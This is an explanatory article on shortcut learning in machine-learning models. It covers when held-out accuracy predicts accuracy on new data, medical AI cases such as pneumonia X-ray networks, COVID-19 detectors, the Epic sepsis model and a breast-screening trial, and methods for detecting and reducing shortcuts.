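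5. Use 60% of the models for this search and 20% to choose between its results, then calculate the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

In one test, 1,800 models were trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested on 71,433 X-rays from another institution. The correlation between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

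Both figures can be true because a large gain on the remaining quarter of the images can outweigh a small loss on the rest. Suppose a better model is 1 point less accurate on the 55,000 images and 10 points more accurate on the other 16,433. Its overall accuracy is then about 1.5 points higher. The result is also limited because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, so a strongly negative correlation can accompany a small loss.

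For each data set, the next table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower that Salaudeen and colleagues report. The figures come from the paper's full list of results, where the correlation for the 55,000 X-rays is −0.46 instead of −0.60. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. The last column is for a subset of the same size, made up of the examples that models most often got wrong.

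| New data | Size of subset | All examples | Subset | Subset, by rank | Hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
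| Camera traps | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The correlations in the table come from models that the program did not use to choose the subsets. With enough examples to choose from, the program could have produced a negative correlation in the models it did use by exploiting chance differences in which pictures each model got right, but those differences would not recur in other models. On the X-rays, the result also held, though less strongly, when the search and the final test used different families of architecture. The subsets therefore reflect something that many models have in common.

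The other controls are less conclusive. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, so size alone is not responsible, but a random subset would be expected to resemble the whole. Subsets of the hardest examples are a better comparison. They gave strong positive correlations for the X-rays, the comments and hospital 4, so difficulty does not explain the OODSelect results there. For VLCS and the camera traps, they gave correlations almost as low as OODSelect did, given the margins of error. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation on the OODSelect subset is positive, so the evidence of a reversal there is weak.

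Even on the X-rays, shortcuts may not be the cause. If some labels are wrong, a better model's predictions will differ from them more often, so a search for images on which better models score worse will pick out the mislabelled ones. The X-ray collections also differ in their labelling guidelines, so a model that had learned one set well could score worse under another. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy elsewhere. The hardest-example control excludes some kinds of label error but not these.

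Salaudeen and colleagues also did not test the subsets on new patients. They tested them on models that had not been used to select the images, but the images were the same. OODSelect provides no rule for deciding whether a new X-ray belongs to the subset, and the selected images differed little from the rest in the available records. For example, 68% had a label for a condition of the lung's lining, compared with 61% overall. A hospital could not use such small differences to identify the patients at risk. The X-ray result does show that accuracy can fail to improve, or can decline, on most of a test set even when the correlation over the whole set is 0.86.

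### What the benchmarks test

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many benchmarks show a line because they do not really test for shortcuts. To do so, a benchmark must make the cue much less reliable than it was in training, or reverse it. Suppose that model A is right 98% of the time where the cue agrees with the label and 50% where it conflicts, while model B is right 95% and 70% of the time:

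| Share of examples where cue and label agree | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (held-out data) | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| 88% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 74.0% | 82.5% |

A benchmark with 88% agreement would still favour model A, which depends more on the cue. The order changes only when agreement falls below about 87%. This could explain why ordinary training often gets the best results on benchmarks meant for methods that avoid spurious correlations. When the researchers audited the leading data sets, most still showed a line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that they advise using benchmarks without one where possible.

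Their argument undermines the inference from better models also doing better on these benchmarks to shortcuts rarely being a problem. The benchmarks are still useful. Someone who wants to know whether a satellite model will work on later images can learn a good deal by testing it on later images, whether or not accuracy on them is linearly related to held-out accuracy. The lack of a linear relationship also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, since noise can produce the same pattern.

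A model that copes with a change in one cue may not cope with a change in another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested versions of the language model OLMo 2 on several sets of sentence pairs, including HANS. After controlling for in-distribution accuracy, it found no clear tendency for versions that did well on one out-of-distribution set to do well on the others.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

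Labels from a new setting are often expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict accuracy without them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses how often two models give the same answer, which researchers can measure without labels. When models' accuracies on held-out data and in the new setting lie on a line, their agreement rates tend to lie on a similar line, which researchers can fit from unlabelled data. Another method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them, then uses the share of new examples above it as the predicted accuracy. A third compares the mix of labels that the model predicts in the new setting with the mix in the held-out data.

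*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 data sets, using 1,444 models. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and real accuracy for these three methods, and how many of the ten had a correlation above 0.7. The last three test sets contain only the group on which models usually do worst.

| New data | Agreement | Confidence | Label mix | Methods above 0.7 |
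|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with distortions | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.990 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 5 |
| Camera traps | 0.422 | 0.370 | −0.062 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.473 | 0.219 | −0.883 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 | −0.825 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women | −0.530 | 0.052 | −0.853 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes the failures on these groups. Models trained on CelebA learn to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently label blond men as not blond. Agreement probably fails for a related reason, because models that share a shortcut give the same wrong answers.

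As a check, the researchers predicted accuracy separately for each of the seven categories in PACS, where no strong spurious correlation defines the groups. Four of the five methods they tried, including agreement and confidence, worked well, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.92 in every category. The fifth reached only 0.28 to 0.51. This result supports the explanation for those four methods, although PACS differs from the other data sets in many ways.

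The check left out the label-mix method, which needs a variety of labels. That method's failure may have a simpler cause. In a test set that contains only blond men, a model that gets every answer right predicts an unusual mix of labels, so it appears inaccurate.

One method succeeded on the waterbirds and a different one on the X-rays. Without labels, a user would not have known which method to trust.

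### When to rely on the line

The line is most useful for choosing between models. Suppose a team has ten candidate models for labelling next year's satellite images. If similar models have followed a line in past years, and the team has no reason to think an important cue has changed, it can reasonably pick the candidate with clearly the highest held-out score. The team still needs labels from the new setting to know how accurate that candidate will be, and about 740 labels are enough to measure its accuracy directly to within five percentage points.

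Held-out scores are a poor basis for choosing between models if the scores are nearly equal, if the models come from different stages of one training run, or if errors on a small group matter more than the average. They are also a poor basis if a cue may stop predicting the label, as when a hospital stops using a mark that appeared on its scans. The team would then need labelled examples in which the cue points to the wrong label, and a random sample from the new setting may contain very few of them.

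## What happened when validated medical models met new patients?

Developers usually test a medical model first on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data (an internal test). Researchers then test some of the finished models on patients from another place or time (external validation). The external score is often lower, and a shortcut is only one possible reason.

Most studies in this area report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. Unlike the AUC, both depend on the risk score above which the hospital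 chooses to flag a patient.

A model can do worse at a new hospital because the patients are harder to diagnose, the scanners produce different images, or the doctors define the disease differently. Its alarms can also become less reliable just because the disease is rarer. Suppose a pneumonia detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals. If 34% of X-rays show pneumonia at the first hospital and 1% do at the second, 82% of its alarms are right at the first and only 8% at the second. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect the AUC, so a fall in AUC must have another cause.

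### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the networks on other patients from these two hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUCs.

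| Training data | NIH patients | Mount Sinai patients | Both groups pooled | Indiana patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled internal test set and 0.815 on Indiana's patients. Despite the lower external AUC, it ranked Indiana's patients slightly better than it ranked the patients within either training hospital. The internal AUC is misleading because about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. If someone picks an ill and a healthy patient at random from the pooled test set, the ill one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH roughly three-quarters of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone, which orders all these pairs correctly,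 gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark left or right, but removing it would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify the hospital.

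This shows only that the clue was available. To test whether the pneumonia networks used it, Zech and colleagues assembled five data sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The data sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
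| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rose whichever hospital had more of the cases, so the rise cannot be due to one hospital's cases being easier. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. How much this harmed Indiana's patients is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error for the balanced and the most unequal data sets overlap.

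Other falls in the first table may have causes other than shortcuts. The network trained only at the NIH scored 0.750 on NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai's. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older, and most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which doctors used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labels also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

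Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

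#### COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays, using data that made such shortcuts almost unavoidable. They took all the X-rays of infected patients from one source and all the others from a different source, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated these detectors. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built hundreds of variants because other teams had published instructions rather than trained models. Their results therefore apply to the general method rather than to any particular published detector.

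The researchers' first data set combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, largely from figures in scientific papers, with the NIH collection. In the second, all the X-rays came from the region of Valencia in Spain, which the researchers expected to reduce shortcut learning. Networks trained on the first data set did very well on held-out images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from the same set and badly on the other set. In the Spanish set, the images of infected patients came from several hospitals and the rest from one, and the two groups dated from different periods.

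DeGrave and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap other than shortcuts. Simpler networks had the same gap, so network size was not responsible. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. They checked this because images in scientific papers might show clearer signs of disease than X-rays of Spanish patients who had merely tested positive.

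To find the cues, the researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced each decision. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the letters marking left and right and the area around the shoulders. The edges of the image also influenced the decisions. The researchers tested the letters by swapping them between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell to about 1/280 of their previous value for the infected one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none caused as large a fall and only four caused a larger rise. Moving the shoulders to the top of an uninfected patient's image raised the odds about 700-fold.

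This is direct evidence of shortcuts, because the lungs stayed the same. It does not show how much of the performance came from each cue. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the performance, since half of it disappeared on outside data and part of the rest may also come from shortcuts. That conclusion is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts caused the entire loss.

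Some shortcuts also work at new hospitals, so external validation will not expose them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front or back, at hospitals that supplied no training data. If infection rates differ similarly between men and women at the training and new hospitals, a detector could rely on sex and still do well in both internal and external validation. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A network that relies on the tube might do well at every hospital but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

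Better data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between infected and uninfected patients. It found them in a collection assembled by computer scientists but not in three curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, since the check covered only sharpness and contrast. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason so few clinically usable imaging models came out of the first year of the pandemic.

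### Changing only the cue

Researchers can also test for a shortcut without a second hospital, by running the model on images of the same patients with and without the cue. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) applied this test to a network that was already an approved medical device in Europe. The network was trained to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin. Doctors often mark suspicious spots with violet ink, so the researchers photographed 130 spots before and after marking them, then cropped the pictures to remove the ink.

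| Pictures | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Benign moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The patients and the share of melanomas were the same in each case, so the ink must have caused most or all of the extra false alarms. The AUC fell only slightly because the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. But a clinic has to use a fixed threshold, and at this one the network classified more than half of the marked benign moles as melanoma. In practice, the number of false alarms would depend on how often doctors mark harmless moles before photographing them. The researchers suggest that ink was more common in the training pictures of melanomas, but they did not test this. The cropped pictures also gave fewer false alarms than the pictures without ink, so the network may have reacted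 to other things around the spot, or the closer view may have helped.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, tested language models that read hospital discharge summaries. The models had to decide whether a patient had each of 16 diseases, such as diabetes or asthma, for which gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis. The researchers asked each question twice, changing one word that gave the patient's gender and leaving the clinical evidence the same. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. The rate was 35.1% for diabetes and 53.5% for high blood pressure.

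At least one answer in each such pair must be wrong, so the models were unreliable. But this does not prove that they had learned to associate a disease with men or women. A model that is close to undecided might change its answer after any small edit. Comparing the effect of changing the patient's gender with that of changing an unimportant word would help settle this. The models had only 7 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Sakib and colleagues also cite an earlier study of GPT-4. In 37% of cases, changing only the patient's gender or race affected whether it ranked the correct diagnosis first.

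### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save a patient's life. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version used logistic regression rather than a deep network, but hospitals had to decide from the developer's test results whether to rely on it, as they would with a deep network.

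According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan researchers tested the model in 2021 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

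The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two figures measure different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out alarms that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was of little use to patients or hospitals. The drop from Epic's figure to 0.63 is therefore not evidence of a shortcut or of unusual patients at Michigan.

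In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) recalculated the model's performance on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, using only the predictions it had made before certain points in time.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
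| Also before any order for a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The researchers think the model was using these orders, and in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens says they suspect that the records reflect clinicians' belief that a patient has sepsis. If so, the model resembled Clever Hans, who also depended on people who already knew the answer. An order for antibiotics is good evidence of sepsis, but the doctor who placed it learns nothing new from an alarm based on it.

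The hospital, the patients and the model were the same throughout, so none of these can explain the fall. Some of it might be explained by the researchers' use of each patient's highest score to calculate the AUC. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while those without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days. A patient without sepsis could therefore have many more predictions, and so more chances of a high score, which would lower the AUC whatever information the model was using. Over whole stays the bias is reversed, because patients with sepsis stayed much longer. Earlier predictions were also based on less information. Orders are still a plausible explanation, since the model used antibiotics as an input. A more direct test would add or remove an order while keeping the rest of the record the same.

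An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had reported benefits from the same model in other clinical settings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the model in external validation.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it.

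| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the patient met the criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first related order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

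The second version did better than the first in all four systems. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first order, which is good evidence that it depends little on clinicians' suspicions. But they also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the patient had no blood count in the first hour, when the model's scores are unreliable without one. The results therefore don't cover all the patients a hospital has to treat.

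The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this version had fixed weights, and Wong and colleagues used one definition of sepsis throughout, so the range must come from differences between the systems. For the second version, Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins outside hospital, and harder to predict at tertiary centres, which treat more complex patients. Both suggestions fit the table, but four systems are too few to separate the causes.

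### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The evidence for AI in breast screening is much more favourable. Gommers and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their breast X-rays read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

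Random assignment makes two large groups alike, apart from small chance differences, in age, risk, scanners and everything else that could affect the results, including things nobody has thought of. A difference in results too large to be chance must then come from how the X-rays were read. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing how the model works. The AI may well use shortcuts, but the trial's results already include any mistakes those shortcuts caused. The results also include the effects of radiologists correcting the AI or wrongly following it, which a test of the model alone would miss.

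The higher detection rate does not mean that AI prevented many interval cancers. Suppose the two groups were the same size and the group without AI had 100 cancers, with 74 found at screening and 26 found afterwards as interval cancers. A 12% reduction would leave about 23 interval cancers in the AI group. If these were 19.5% of that group's cancers, the total would be about 118, of which screening found 95. AI-supported screening would then have found about 21 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about three.

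Because assignment was random, the AI group is unlikely to have started with so many more cancers. Many of the extra cancers detected would probably have stayed hidden until a later screening or never caused symptoms. Early detection may save lives in the first case but leads to unnecessary treatment in the second. The detection rate cannot show how many there were of each.

The trial also does not establish that the AI would do as well elsewhere. Random assignment made the two Swedish groups comparable with each other, but not with women in another country, where the scanners, radiologists and time between screenings may differ. A later version of the software is a different model, and the experiments with random seeds showed that two models with the same average score can behave differently on unusual images. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the AI made things worse,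 as with the chest X-rays that OODSelect found. A screening programme in another country would have good reason to try the system after this trial, but would still have to check the results on its own patients.

In the largest validation of the sepsis model, Wong and colleagues measured how well its second version predicts sepsis, but they did not design the study to show whether patients are better off when a hospital uses that version.

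### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance for makers of medical devices that contain AI. It recommends testing devices on data that represent the intended patients and are independent of the development data. It also recommends reporting results for subgroups and describing any plan to monitor performance after release. The guidance is not legally binding.

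Reporting results by subgroup would have helped with the pneumonia network, which had a pooled AUC of 0.931 but AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 at the two hospitals. It would have helped less with the skin-cancer device, unless someone had thought to treat marked moles as a subgroup.

Approval also cannot determine how a hospital should use a model. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 and Emory needed one of 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to validate the model locally, and they report that health systems commonly introduce sepsis models without doing so. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

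Monitoring a model in use is harder than testing it beforehand because the model can change the data. An alarm may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and Wong and colleagues' study used these orders as part of its definition of sepsis. Some alarms could therefore have been counted as correct only because of the orders they prompted. The share of patients who met the definition did not change after the hospitals introduced the second version, which suggests that the effect was small, but the researchers say this problem has no standard solution.

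## Can shortcuts be found and removed before deployment?

The skin-cancer device and the first Epic sepsis model were already on the market when researchers documented their faults. To find such faults earlier, developers need tests that ordinary held-out validation doesn't include. To fix the faults, they also need a way to stop a network from using a cue that lowered its training error.

### Kinds of stress test

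Stress tests can look for shortcuts in three ways:

- Subgroup tests use ordinary test data but report accuracy separately for each group, such as the blond men in CelebA. The tester has to know which group each example belongs to, and the smallest group has to be large enough to measure.
- Shifted tests use data in which something has changed, such as blurred pictures or X-rays from another hospital. They can reveal a problem that nobody predicted, but they seldom identify its cause, because many things usually change at once.
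- Matched-pair tests change one feature of an example and leave the rest alone, as when researchers photographed the same moles with and without ink. If the model's answer changes, that feature is responsible, provided that the edit changed nothing else. The tester has to choose the feature in advance.

Developers can use the results of one kind of test to prepare for another. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on their COVID-19 X-rays only after a test on shifted data had shown that something was wrong.

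### UNMASK

Matched pairs require a list of cues to edit, and people may not think of all of them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system that draws up the list automatically for models that classify text:

1. A language model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false for any example, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation.
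2. Another language model checks that the code matches its description, and the first one rewrites faulty code. The system then merges patterns that pick out nearly the same examples.
3. The system runs each pattern on a sample of 5,000 training examples and tests whether it tends to occur with a particular label. It does this on one part of the sample and repeats the test on the rest, which removes most chance links.
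4. For each remaining pattern, the system looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier gives them the associated label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
5. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model judges whether the right answer is still the same.
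6. The system compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. The pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers this probability by a statistically significant amount of more than three percentage points.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, with BERT and with RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained on much more text. Both models are old, but earlier research had established which shortcuts they use, so the results could be checked against it. The first three steps produced ten patterns, including negation and three versions of word overlap. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis "never" or "no", multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it. A correlation in the training data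 is therefore a reason to test a model, but it doesn't show that the model relies on that correlation.

The researchers also checked for false alarms, using BERT models that judge whether reviews are positive or negative. Words that express an opinion are legitimate evidence for these labels, not shortcuts. The system tested 13 patterns of such words and correctly flagged none. This result shows that rewriting a text does not by itself make a classifier less confident, although it comes from a single training run on each of two data sets.

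The edits are less precise than adding ink to a mole. When an example contains several patterns, the system usually removes them together, so it can attribute one pattern's effect to another. An audit of 100 accepted edits found that 94 left the correct answer unchanged. The system also cannot find cues that are hard to express as a line of code, such as topic or style. In a collection of online comments annotated for mentions of eight groups of people, it found patterns for six groups but missed men and women.

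### Heat maps and other explanations

Developers often look for shortcuts in image models using heat maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a decision. Heat maps helped reveal the source tag on the horse photographs and the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays, but in both cases the cue was visible and somebody recognised it as irrelevant.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also work for someone who does not know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, every picture of one class shared a cue, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class.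 For the comparison networks, the figure was below 10%.

When the tag was in the picture, the heat maps highlighted it both for networks that relied on it and for networks that ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, depending on the method, and 0.73 to 0.81 for those that did not. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

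Someone who does not suspect the tag might look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps would not help this person detect the shortcut. Their measurements support this less clearly, because the two kinds of network often produced quite different maps for such pictures. However, a developer with only one network has no second map to compare, and a difference would not show that a tag caused it.

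The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Some saw heat maps, some saw scores for how much the network depended on concepts such as stripes, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced a decision, and a control group saw only the predictions. For networks that relied on a cue, people who had not been warned gave a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations seem to have made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only for people who had been warned about possible cues and saw the concept scores.

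These experiments cover only a few methods and only image networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure success and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

Checking thousands of heat maps by eye is also impractical. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the source tag, used a program that sorts the maps into clusters, which should each match one strategy the network uses. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried this on pictures with known cues. It worked almost perfectly for artificial pictures whose cue was background brightness. Celebrity photographs in which the cue was gender tended to group by background colour instead. In tissue images, a black bar on a few pictures hid the colour difference between images from two hospitals. Fully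 automatic clustering almost never gave usable results, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have done the same.

### How many exceptions a test needs

Suppose a developer suspects that a model relies on a cue and wants to show that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of the exceptions, the examples in which cue and label conflict. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of getting n independent exceptions all right would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 exceptions without an error therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

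A random sample has to be much larger to contain that many. If 0.5% of examples are exceptions, as in the earlier example of a cue that is right 99.5% of the time, the numbers are:

| Errors on the exceptions | Exceptions needed | Random examples needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 60,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 95,000 |
| 2 | 628 | about 126,000 |

The earlier test set of 18,450 examples had only about 92 exceptions, so a model that got all of them right could still have an error rate on exceptions as high as 3.2%.

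Collecting 300 exceptions on purpose takes far less work than labelling 60,000 random examples, but the developer must already know the cue and needs a separate set for each additional one. The calculation is also valid only if the 300 are typical of the exceptions that will occur in deployment. For example, testing on 300 photographs of gulls in car parks would give only weak evidence of how well the model classifies ducks in a forest.

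### Group-robust training

Most research on removing shortcuts uses Waterbirds, the bird pictures from earlier sections. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the pictures for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of land or water. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. The exceptions are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

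A network trained in the ordinary way was right on 97.3% of test pictures with the same mix of groups as the training set, but its accuracy on the group where it did worst, called worst-group accuracy, was only 60.0%. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training pictures, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of those pictures. Group-robust training instead minimises the error of the group whose average error is currently highest. It does this by giving each group a weight and raising the weights of groups with high error as training proceeds.

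This failed at first, because large networks can memorise the exceptions. If a network gets every training picture right, all the groups have almost no training error, and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents the network from fitting every picture. They also tested the method on hair colour in CelebA:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
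|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group-robust | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group-robust, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |

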